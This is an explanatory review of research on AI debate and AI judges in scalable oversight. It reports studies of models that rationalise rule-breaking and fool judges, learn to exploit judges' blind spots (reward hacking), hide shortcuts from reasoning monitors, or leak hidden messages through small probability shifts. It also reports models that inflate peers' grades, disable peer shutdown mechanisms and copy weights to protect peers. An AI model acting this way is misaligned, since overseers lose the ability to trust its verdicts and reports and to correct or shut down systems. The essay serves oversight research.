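Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one strong system argues for an assigned answer and the judge questions the system. The assigned answer is wrong half the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a worst case of training on human feedback, where a model can learn to sound right to people who cannot check its answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that one person questioning one model is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy.

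Consultancy is the closest experimental model of a captured judge, because a single informed party supplies both the facts and their interpretation. It lasts only one session, though, so it can show how a judge is misled but not whether the effect persists.

Assigning the consultant the wrong answer half the time also makes debate look better than it should, since few real advisers are wrong that often. Some later experiments therefore use *open consultancy*, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend.

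### When the judge cannot see the text

Michael and colleagues used people as debaters, including 12 members of a university debating team, to stand in for future AI systems. The debaters read a science fiction story, while the judge saw only a question about it, two possible answers, the debaters' arguments and the short quotations they chose to reveal. Before the arguments began, judges nearly always put the odds close to 50–50, so they would have done little better than chance without help. The researchers also repeated the experiment with GPT-4 debating in place of people.

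| Who argued | Judge accuracy in debate | Accuracy in consultancy | Consultant defending the right answer | Consultant defending the wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 84% | 74% | about 88% | 60% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% | 74% | 87% |

(The 88% is an estimate from the other two consultancy figures for people.)

Human consultants who defended a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of judges' mistakes with human consultants, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. This is capture by information on a small scale, and in a debate, an opponent who has read the story can prevent it by quoting the missing passage. GPT-4 was so bad at deception that judges did better when it defended the wrong answer, which helps explain why debate had no advantage with GPT-4.

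Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used models as debaters on the same kind of story. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help and 88% after a debate. For weaker models acting as judges, the figures were 48% and 76%. Making the debaters more persuasive made judges more accurate. By contrast, Recchia and colleagues note that in consultancy, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and were right less often as a result. When the judge cannot see the evidence, the presence of an opponent can therefore make persuasive skill improve the judge's accuracy instead of reducing it.

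### When the judge can see everything

The plant checker can, in principle, look up any page of the analysis, but it has difficulty working out whether the analysis is right. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested judges on some tasks that hid an article from them and on others, in subjects such as mathematics, coding and logic, that hid nothing.

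When advocates were assigned their answers, judges did better with debate than with consultancy. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate helped mainly on tasks where the article was hidden from the judge. On the other tasks its advantage was small or absent. Even with hidden articles, judges using debate did worse than a judge who could read the article. When the advocates chose their own answers, judges accepted wrong ones less often in debate than in open consultancy. Results were similarly modest in the skill-rating experiments of Engels and colleagues, where the best chain of debates did barely better than guessing.

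*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) investigates why results vary so much. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. The judge could see everything except the official answer. Compared with open consultancy, adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings, mainly because judges stopped accepting wrong solutions. It made no difference in the other two.

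Debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In one pairing where debate did not help, the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking fell from 82% under consultancy to 31% under debate. The judge had started to summarise what the experts said instead of testing it, so adding a second expert made it less independent. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but they give developers both conditions to measure before relying on a debate.

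On the visual puzzles, most of the judges' remaining errors came from adopting the proposer's way of seeing the puzzle. This resembles capture by framing, and it happened even though the judges could see the whole puzzle.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges have strong views on many real questions, though not about an unfamiliar science fiction story. Irving and colleagues worried that a debater could win by telling people what they already believe.

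In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3. Model judges that imitated the participants' backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy after debates, compared with 70.1% for the participants.

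Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested judges on ten little-known scientific and technological topics. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate. Among those who questioned a consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance. However, the debate group happened to start ten points lower, and with only 80 to 90 people in each group, the nine-point gap at the end could also be due to chance.

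Combining several people's verdicts helped more. The researchers sorted participants' verdicts into small groups afterwards and calculated how each group would have voted. When confident members' votes counted for more, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate before giving a final answer did not improve accuracy further.

Debate was less dependable with models as judges. It raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief, it chose the right answer 13% of the time before the debate and 8% afterwards.

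When seven-judge panels of identical models discussed the debate, judges in the minority also gave up right answers more often (16.5% of the time) than wrong ones (8.6%). In panels of different models, they gave up right answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8%. A developer who wants a panel to resist a mistaken majority should therefore care more about varying the models than about adding judges, since going from three judges to seven did not significantly improve final accuracy in any arrangement.

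### Persuading a judge who hears both sides

A refutation works only if the judge recognises it. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one AI-written debate about a detective story, in which one debater accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side also used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, a logical fallacy or extra length. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether that side was right or wrong.

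Only 30% of participants could say which side had used a trick, and those who could were less likely to choose that side. The researchers had kept only tricks that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may sway people less. Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But the study used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so some of that difference may come from the stories.

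Without an opponent, the truth may have little advantage. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that when people were unsure of an answer, language models could persuade them of true and false claims equally well. False claims did relatively worse only with people who were already confident of the truth. If false claims are as persuasive as true ones, debate has to rely on the opponent to refute them.

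Training adds pressure on the judge, because over many rounds a model can learn what fools it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems using rewards from a weaker, fixed judge. Without an opponent, the model learned to exploit the judge's blind spots, so the judge's verdicts became less accurate and its approval kept rising while the solutions got worse. When the same model also learned to criticise solutions, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The model's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% and did not fall afterwards, compared with peaks of 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for training on correct answers.

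This result depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this but also removed some useful explanation. Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which solutions improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. An opponent that stops one debater from exploiting the judge can therefore start exploiting the judge too.

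### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A dishonest debater can also hide a lie in an argument too large to search. This is the *obfuscated arguments* problem, which arose unprompted in debate experiments that Beth Barnes described in 2020.

Suppose a debater claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that the number is not prime, so both debaters know the claim is false. But the test does not reveal the factors, and finding them could be beyond any available computer. The dishonest debater divides the numbers up to the square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. The honest debater has to choose one to challenge and will probably choose a true one. The dishonest debater can then divide that range into ten more.

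One solution, used in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), is to have debaters write out the entire argument in enough detail for a person to judge any step. Debaters then can't hide a flaw in steps they leave out, but they also lose the short path through a long argument that made debate attractive.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the short path and change the opponent's job.

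1. The *prover* breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. The *estimator* says how likely each of these is to be true, and how their truth is connected.
3. The prover picks one smaller claim and says whether its estimated probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover breaks that claim down in turn, and the process repeats until a claim is simple enough for a person to judge.
5. In each round, the prover scores points for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's error, and the estimator loses the same number. Later rounds count for more.

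In the prime number example, the estimator can answer that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each claim then has a 90% chance of being true, although the overall claim is certainly false. If the prover picks a range and bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 points nine times in ten and loses 0.9 points the other time, so its average gain is zero. The estimator can therefore keep the prover from profiting from the false claim without finding the factor, because it is accurate about its own uncertainty.

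### What the proof needs

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any strategy a dishonest prover uses in this game, some estimator with not too much more computing power than the prover can stop it from profiting on average. They also prove that an honest prover can beat any estimator, however powerful, if the prover knows the answers to all its smaller claims and its argument is *stable*.

An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts cause only small doubt about its conclusion. Formally, if each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing, where ρ is a modest number. Suppose 200 of 300 studies support a drug. At least 50 of the 200 would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so if each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of losing the majority is at most 4%, and ρ is 4. In a proof with 1,000 steps that must all hold,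 the same 1% doubt about each step could leave little confidence in the conclusion.

An estimator can defeat a correct proof of that kind by casting slight doubt on every step. The game therefore rejects some true claims, but its protection against false ones does not depend on stability. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which a 2026 version corrects by changing how it measures stability.

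The guarantee may require a lot of computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' bound on the estimator's work grows with 2³ᵠ, where *q* is the number of parts in each split. With ten parts, that factor is about a billion, so each split has to be small. The reward for honesty also shrinks as the argument gets deeper. With a ρ of 4 and five levels, training would need on the order of 1,000 debates to get a useful signal. If the opponent challenged one of ten parts at random at each level, training would need about 100,000 debates.

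The proof also assumes that training reaches an equilibrium and that people judge the simplest claims correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human errors as an open problem. If the people judging these claims all share a mistaken idea of what makes a valve safe, the estimator's best strategy is to predict that idea.

### Why opponents might cooperate

Tirole's worker and engineer had a reason to collude because their combined pay depended on the engineer's report. In a zero-sum debate, the debaters' combined reward is always the same, so no bargain can increase it. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest, but nobody can define honesty precisely in advance, and two debaters with a shared reward could agree on consistent lies. A debater might also hack the software that runs the debate so that both sides win every time.

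Even in a zero-sum game, two copies of a model could share an aim unrelated to the score. Training would discourage either copy from losing a debate for the sake of that aim, but not from pursuing it in ways that don't change who wins.

A debater may have plenty of room to influence its judge on questions outside the debate. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) imagine a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe and also wants the judge to blame poor maintenance. The debater can win with accurate evidence, selected so that most of it also points to neglect. The judge then reaches the right verdict about the bridge, but also forms a view of the maintenance crew that nobody debated.

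In their mathematical model, a debater reports a probability in each round, and the opponent objects only if it is clearly wrong. The debater shifts every report by a small amount Δ, in a direction that encodes the extra message. Over *T* rounds, the information that reaches the judge grows roughly with Δ²*T* until the message is complete. A shift of 0.01 conveys very little after 100 rounds but could convey much of a simple message after 10,000. Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent also challenge the average error over recent rounds. Averaging over 100 rounds would expose a steady shift about a tenth the size of the smallest one detectable in a single round, but it might not catch a less regular pattern of shifts.

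### What neither debater mentions

An opponent can supply a missing fact only if it knows the fact and expects to gain by mentioning it. If two copies of a model both overlook the unsupported assumptions about safety valves, the judge won't hear about them, however vigorous the debate. Developers have a good reason to use copies, because Irving and colleagues warn that a debater much stronger than its opponent may get away with lies the opponent can't refute. Copies are equally strong, but they have the same blind spots. Two different models of similar strength would probably be safer, provided they did not learn their assumptions from the same data.

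A shared framing is harder to correct than a missing fact. The plant analysis, for example, counts a plant as safe if it passes every simulated emergency. A debater who is losing under that definition has an obvious reason to attack it, so debate can expose a framing that only one side accepts. Debate cannot do this if both debaters take the definition for granted, or if the question they are given already contains it. Michael and colleagues warn that debaters might also lead a judge to accept a version of the question that works against the judge's own interests.

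The judge can also cause the problem. If it considers the definition obviously correct, a debater who attacks the definition will lose, and training will teach both debaters to stop attacking it. The judge will then see two capable opponents repeatedly disagree about everything except the definition, and may reasonably take their agreement as evidence that it is sound. Someone outside the debate would have to ask which emergencies nobody had simulated.

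## When do AI judges side with the system they are judging?

Most AI judges work without a debate. A developer shows the judge a model's output, often with that model's own explanation, and asks for a verdict. The judge may favour the overseen model because its explanation is persuasive, because the two models are similar, or because the judge knows what will happen to the overseen model if it fails. Nearly all experiments on these effects test one judge on one case at a time, so they can detect favouritism but not the lasting shift that capture requires.

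### When the explanation persuades

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it seems an obvious way to check them. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) studied what happens to this reasoning when training has taught a model behavior that breaks rules it receives later.

Howe and Carroll trained five versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model. One version earned rewards for complying with harmful requests, and each of the other four for always making one kind of choice, such as a safe option over a gamble, or a benefit now over a larger one later. In each of ten rounds, each version wrote 16 answers to every training question, and training pushed it towards the highest-scoring answer and away from the lowest. They then gave each version written rules that required the opposite behaviour, and asked it to reason through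 the rules before answering.

As training went on, the models more often broke the rules while describing their choices as consistent with them. In one test, a model could take a finely made katana now or a legendary sword in a year, and its rules told it to choose whatever brought the greatest long-term benefit. The model chose the katana, reasoning that the legendary sword might not live up to its promise and that it might not need a sword by then.

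The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. It received the rules, the question and the reasoning, and had to decide whether the answer was correct. It accepted the katana and called the argument "a reasonable interpretation" of the rule. When given such answers without the reasoning, it correctly marked them wrong.

Among the experiments on AI judges, this one comes closest to capture by framing. The judge was given the rule and could apply it correctly, but it dropped its own reading and adopted the overseen model's. The model's training rewards depended on its answers, not on whether it convinced a judge, and the excuses developed as a by-product.

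The reasoning persuaded the judge in only a small share of cases (Howe and Carroll give no figure), and most frontier models recognised it as rationalisation. The instructions in the four choice settings also made rationalisation easier by asking the model first which option appealed to it and then how each rule supported that option. Rationalisation still increased without this first step, but by less. Howe and Carroll also doubt that a developer would train a model entirely on examples that conflict with its later rules, and they leave open what would happen if only 5% of the examples did.

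Even when the judge's only task was to rate how genuine the reasoning was, it needed careful tuning. With one set of instructions, it missed 20% of the rationalisations, and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro had to catch them. With another set, it was too suspicious. Early in training, almost 60% of one version's answers followed the rules, but the judge rated only 45% of the reasoning as mostly genuine or better.

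### When the judged system answers back

When a checker objects to an assumption about safety valves, the strong system may reply. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) measured how readily models abandon an answer when somebody disputes it. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions on subjects from medicine to logic, and paired each model's answer with a conflicting one from another model. They chose the pairs so that the model's own answer was right about half the time.

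In one condition, the model saw both answers side by side and picked the one it judged better. In the others, a user who disagreed gave the conflicting answer in a reply. On average, models adopted the conflicting answer 43.6% of the time when they saw the answers side by side and 56.1% of the time when the same argument came as a reply. Only GPT-4o mini adopted it less often after a reply (37.6%) than side by side (46.1%).

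| How the conflicting answer arrived | Models gave up a right answer | Models gave up a wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Side by side with their own | 31% | 56% |
| As a reply with full reasoning | 45% | 66% |
| As a formal reply with no reasoning | 16% | 32% |
| As the remark "The answer should be ..." | 76% | 93% |

The short remark was the most persuasive, even though it gave no reasons. A model may take it for a correction from someone who knows the answer, in which case deferring would be sensible in an ordinary chat. But when the model is judging another system, the same deference would favor any system that states its conclusion firmly.

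Some of this yielding was correct. Models gave up wrong answers more often than right ones in every condition, and they tended to yield to better rebuttals. When Kim and Khashabi had another model score 319 of the exchanges on a 25-point scale, successful rebuttals scored about 0.9 points higher than the original reasoning on average, while unsuccessful ones scored 2.6 points lower.

Whether a reply improves the final verdict depends on how often the judge was right at first. Suppose 90 of a checker's 100 objections to the plant analysis are sound, and the strong system answers each objection with a full argument. At the rates in the table, the checker would withdraw about 41 sound objections and 7 mistaken ones. Those rates come from multiple-choice questions, which are a poor guide to the exact numbers for plant safety, but any checker that is usually right and withdraws objections at similar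 rates would lose more sound objections than mistaken ones.

This is an ordinary bias towards whoever is talking to the model. It becomes a bias towards the strong system if the developer's software presents that system's replies to the judge as user messages.

### What nobody showed the judge

Some judges approve bad work because they lack the material they need to find its faults. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a system retrieved three passages and answered that they did not include the cost. A judge that saw only this careful, fluent answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range.

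Kumar and colleagues repeated this comparison on a large benchmark of claims and their sources, using three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it doesn't flag, so guessing scores 0.5. The three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

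A poorly informed judge can also damage the work it oversees. In a test of how well a system followed detailed instructions, its first drafts met 84% of the requirements. After the system revised them using reports from a judge that had not seen the instructions, they met only 70%, and the loss grew with each round of feedback. When the system was told to revise without a report, its drafts met 87%, and when it was given a correct list of the failures, they met 90%. A judge that saw the user's request but not the detailed requirements did nearly as much harm as one that saw neither.

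Giving the judge only the most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of its ability to find errors. This is encouraging for a checker that cannot process 500 pages at once, provided somebody neutral picks the pages, as the researchers did in these experiments. Capture by information begins when the strong system picks them, and a developer might then see a checker read a small, well-organised selection and find little wrong.

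Kumar and colleagues, who work for a company called Hosho, committed to 83 numerical predictions before running the experiments. Of the 81 they could test, 32 came true by their own standard, so the evidence for their explanatory theory is weaker than the evidence for the large gap between judges with and without the source.

Training can accidentally hide evidence from a judge. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways of scoring well without properly doing the task) was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, while shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

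A judge who relied on the reasoning would have seen a large improvement. The penalty had taught the model which thoughts not to write down, so the record that reached the judge was skewed in the model's favour. Google cites the episode as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning. The episode was a single accident rather than a designed experiment, and it concerns the evidence available to judges rather than their verdicts. Still, it shows how a relay chain could become less informative even if no judge in it changed their standards.

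### Judging one's own work

Developers often ask a coding model to write a program and then, in the same conversation, to say whether it is safe to use. This saves money because the model has already processed the material. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that asking in the same conversation also makes the model a more lenient judge.

Khullar and colleagues tested ten models on tasks that included repairing software, reviewing code for security risks and handling emails. They kept the work under judgment fixed and changed only where it appeared. A model might rate a piece of code in a fresh conversation, where it was presented as something a user had pasted in. It might also rate the code in the same response in which it wrote it, or in its next response.

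In the software repair test, real test suites determined whether each repair worked. When GPT-5 rated its own repairs in a fresh conversation, it rated a working repair above a broken one 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when it gave the rating in the same response as the repair, and to 92% when it gave the rating in its next response. The ratings rose more for broken repairs than for working ones.

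Some effects were larger. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction hidden in the project's files. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 in the conversation where the leak had happened. Shifts towards greater severity were between a tenth and a fifth as common as shifts towards leniency.

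Telling a model in a fresh conversation that it had written the code changed the average rating by less than about half a point out of 10, which suggests that the bias isn't simply favoritism toward code labeled as the model's own. The bias depended on where the code appeared in the conversation, and it was strongest when the model really had written the code. Claude Sonnet 4's ratings still separated good repairs from bad ones 99% of the time when GPT-5's repairs were presented as its own earlier work in the same conversational formats.

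This makes the bias easy to miss. A developer who tests a judge on stored code from other models will measure 99%, but will get about 90% after deploying the judge on its own code. Khullar and colleagues compare the effect to commitment bias in people, who tend to defend a decision because they made it. Tirole's colonel has a similar problem, but his motive is to protect his reputation, since reporting his regiment's mistakes means admitting that he supervised it poorly.

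The result is ordinary bias in the sense that a change of format mostly removes it. But its effect on the principal would be hard to distinguish from collusion, because a model judges its own actions more leniently. Khullar and colleagues stress that the models they tested were very unlikely to be scheming. They conclude that showing that models are not scheming would not rule out failures of this kind, and that finding such failures would not prove scheming. The bias did not appear for every model in every setting, and because the tasks were short, the results do not show how it would develop over hours of autonomous work.

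### Judges that make the same mistakes

A checker can be a different model from the strong system, in a separate conversation, and still resemble it closely. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of this resemblance. Counting how often two models agree is not enough, because two very accurate models will agree on most questions just by being right. Their measure compares the actual agreement with the agreement that independent mistakes would produce:

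similarity = (actual agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right 64% of the time. Both would be wrong 4% of the time and would pick the same wrong option in a third of those cases, which adds about 1.3%. The expected agreement is therefore 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. If they agreed on only 65.3%, it would be 0. (The full measure also takes account of how much probability each model gives to every option.)

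Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them on this measure, even after allowing for the models' accuracy, and that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found a similar trend. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third of the time expected if they had picked at random among three wrong options. Models from the same developer shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

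A judge may prefer work similar to its own partly because it is familiar. Khullar and colleagues cite Wataoka and colleagues (2024), who found that judges gave higher scores to text they found more predictable, and a model's own text is predictable to it. They also cite evidence from Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2025) that judges favour other models from the same family. Some of this preference could be legitimate, since a strong model may favour answers like its own because they are good. Distinguishing this from favouritism requires comparisons that control for quality, as Goel and colleagues tried to do.

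Such shared mistakes are blind spots until the strong system's training starts to reward work that exploits them, at which point they become capture. Adding more checkers of the same kind does little to catch these mistakes.

### When the judge knows the stakes

A judge might also favour a model to spare it the consequences of a bad verdict. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Context Over Content* by adding a short notice to a judge's instructions. One notice said that models with consistently low scores would be retrained, another that they would be permanently shut down, and a third that models with consistently high scores would be deployed to millions of people. A baseline condition had no notice.

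Three open models judged the same 1,520 answers as safe or unsafe under all four conditions. Some answers were plainly fine, some were refusals and some were openly harmful, but the borderline answers were the most revealing. One of these accurately explained which household chemicals react to form toxic vapours but gave no safety warnings. The table gives the share of borderline answers from one benchmark that each judge called unsafe.

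| Judge | No notice | Low scores lead to retraining | Low scores lead to shutdown | High scores lead to deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32-billion-parameter version) | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |

Every notice made every judge more lenient on these answers. Gupta and colleagues emphasise the fall from 33.1% to 23.3%. In part of their discussion they attribute it to the shutdown notice, but in their results it follows the deployment notice, and the shutdown notice lowered that judge's figure by only 2.3 points. DeepSeek-V3 had a larger fall, from 73.8% to 61.3%, on a smaller set of general questions, also after the deployment notice.

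The average effect was much smaller, between 2.2 and 3.5 percentage points across the two safety benchmarks. Verdicts became more lenient in 46 of the 72 comparisons on those benchmarks, became stricter in 16 and did not change in 10. Nearly all the shifts towards strictness were on one benchmark, where Qwen2.5-72B called slightly more borderline answers unsafe after the shutdown and deployment notices.

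Gupta and colleagues expected the deployment notice to make judges stricter, since a mistake would then affect millions of people, and they call its actual effect a paradox. The effect is less puzzling if the judges favor whatever benefits the model, because a high score does so in all three cases. A third possibility is that any notice marked as important makes these judges more lenient, whatever it says. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because it included no irrelevant notice and none in which a low score would help the model.

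Leniency can also reduce errors. Qwen2.5-72B wrongly called 10% of the plainly safe answers on the first benchmark unsafe, and all three notices reduced this to 7.3%. The notices seem to have made the judges less likely to call answers unsafe in general, which hurt accuracy on harmful answers and improved it on safe ones.

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning, so Gupta and colleagues searched it for signs that the judge had taken the notice into account. They found none in 4,560 judgments and concluded that reading the reasoning would not reveal this bias. But they searched for a list of words and phrases, so they could have missed references to the stakes in other words. The list also included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which a model reasoning thousands of times about dangerous requests would probably sometimes use for unrelated reasons. A count of exactly zero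 therefore raises some doubt about whether the search worked as intended.

### Grading a colleague

Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, gave the judge a history with the model it was judging, whereas the notices in the previous experiment contained no information about that model. They placed eight leading models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, in scenarios at a fictional AI company. They gave each model a task that, if done honestly, would lead to another model's shutdown, and did not instruct it to prevent the shutdown.

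*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication published on LessWrong, describes the grading tests. In one, the model scored 20 of its peer's outputs against a benchmark, knowing that a peer would be taken out of service if it scored below a certain level. The outputs were bad enough to fail. In another, the model graded a year of financial results from A to C. The company had made steady losses, so its guidelines required a C, which meant the peer would be shut down. A further test compared the grades a model gave when it believed people were monitoring it with those it gave when it believed they were not.

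The judge learned about its peer from a company file or a stored memory that summarised their past work together. The summary included a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 for a good collaborator, 5.2 for a mixed one and 2.1 for a bad one.

All eight models protected their peers in some way, even bad collaborators, though they protected good ones more. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes the reasoning some graders wrote in notes they believed were private. Gemini 3 Pro invented elaborate technical justifications for marking wrong answers as right, to lift the peer above the threshold. Gemini 3 Flash weighed accurate reporting against protecting its partner. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually refused the task openly, calling it unethical and arguing that the peer deserved an appeal.

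The most widely reported figures are for behaviors other than grading. Gemini 3 Flash disabled a trusted peer's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another server in up to 97%. Inflated grades are less conspicuous but probably more relevant, because developers already use models to grade models, and a checker normally has no access to shutdown controls.

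The replication confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios with five of the models, using 50 trials for each combination of model, scenario and type of peer. Its rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original rates, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 points. Potter and colleagues also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same settings, perhaps because Google had changed the model. Both teams used another model, GPT-4.1-mini, to extract the grades from the transcripts, and the replicators checked a sample of 50 by hand.

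This work suggests that a lack of memory may not protect an AI checker from the effects of familiarity. Tirole's foremen and the Florida restaurant inspectors grew lenient through repeated contact, which a checker without a memory cannot have. But the models in this work had no real past with their peers, and a short written summary of one was enough to shift their behaviour. A developer who gives a checker notes on its earlier work with a strong system, perhaps so that it doesn't have to relearn the system's habits, might also make it more lenient.

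### Is it solidarity?

Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers suggested two possible causes, "something resembling AI solidarity" and a general reluctance to harm other agents. Kahn lists other possible causes, including role-playing and patterns learned from human writing, in which people often protect their colleagues. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, told him that her team did not know the reason. Peter Wallich, a researcher who was not involved in the study, calls the idea of solidarity between models "a bit too anthropomorphic" in *AI models lie, cheat and steal to protect other models* (2026).

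The best evidence against solidarity between AI systems comes from the replication. *Peer preservation in LLMs* reports tests that kept the history of collaboration the same but replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade. Across four models, protection of the human did not differ significantly from protection of the AI. Loyalty to other AI systems would predict a difference, while a general reluctance to hurt colleagues, or a habit of playing a decent co-worker in an office scenario, would not.

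Some models do treat models of their own family differently in other situations. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) measured how much consideration five models showed for other models' apparent welfare, for example by supporting an assistant that expressed distress. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more consideration for their own family than for other models. Cassel and colleagues caution that they measured behaviour that looks considerate, whose cause is unknown. Some favouritism within a model family therefore remains possible, which would matter to a developer who uses an older Claude or Gemini to oversee a newer one.

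For the principal, whether the leniency would also occur outside the laboratory matters more than its cause. Other researchers at Google DeepMind had found that models in earlier tests of self-preservation misbehaved mainly when their instructions stressed achieving a goal above everything else. According to Song, her team's instructions contained no such language. The scenarios were still unusual because they told the judge exactly which grade would end the other model's existence. Most real graders don't have this information, although a judge could guess it from a company's files.

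A judge that inflates a grade to clear a threshold knows the correct standard and departs from it, so none of this is capture by framing. In the replication's weight-copying test, 99% of Kimi K2.5's misbehaving transcripts showed the model noticing the conflict with its instructions and then justifying what it did. The AI graders are more like the Australian nursing-home inspectors who sympathised with the homes they inspected, but the inspectors' sympathy explained little about how strictly they enforced the rules, whereas the AI graders acted on theirs.

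### Do stronger judges do better?

A more capable judge is better at recognising a bad argument, though the improvement can level off. Most frontier models detected the rationalisations that persuaded Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In the experiment by Kim and Khashabi, the smallest model in the GPT-4.1 family gave up 66.5% of its correct answers after a fully reasoned reply, while the middle-sized one gave up 20.8% and the largest 23.5%.

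Capability helps much less with the other causes. It can't replace a missing source, as Kumar and colleagues showed with expensive judges. More reasoning did not consistently reduce the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found in models judging their own work. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, was about as sensitive to notices about the stakes as a judge with 32 billion. Greater capability seems to worsen the problem of shared mistakes, because the best models have the most errors in common.

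The evidence is mixed on whether larger models or more reasoning reduce peer protection. In the replication, larger Qwen3.5 models generally protected peers less than smaller ones, though not at every step from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters. Allowing more reasoning increased the behaviour in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. Several of the most advanced models of early 2026 also protected peers, so size alone evidently does not prevent it.

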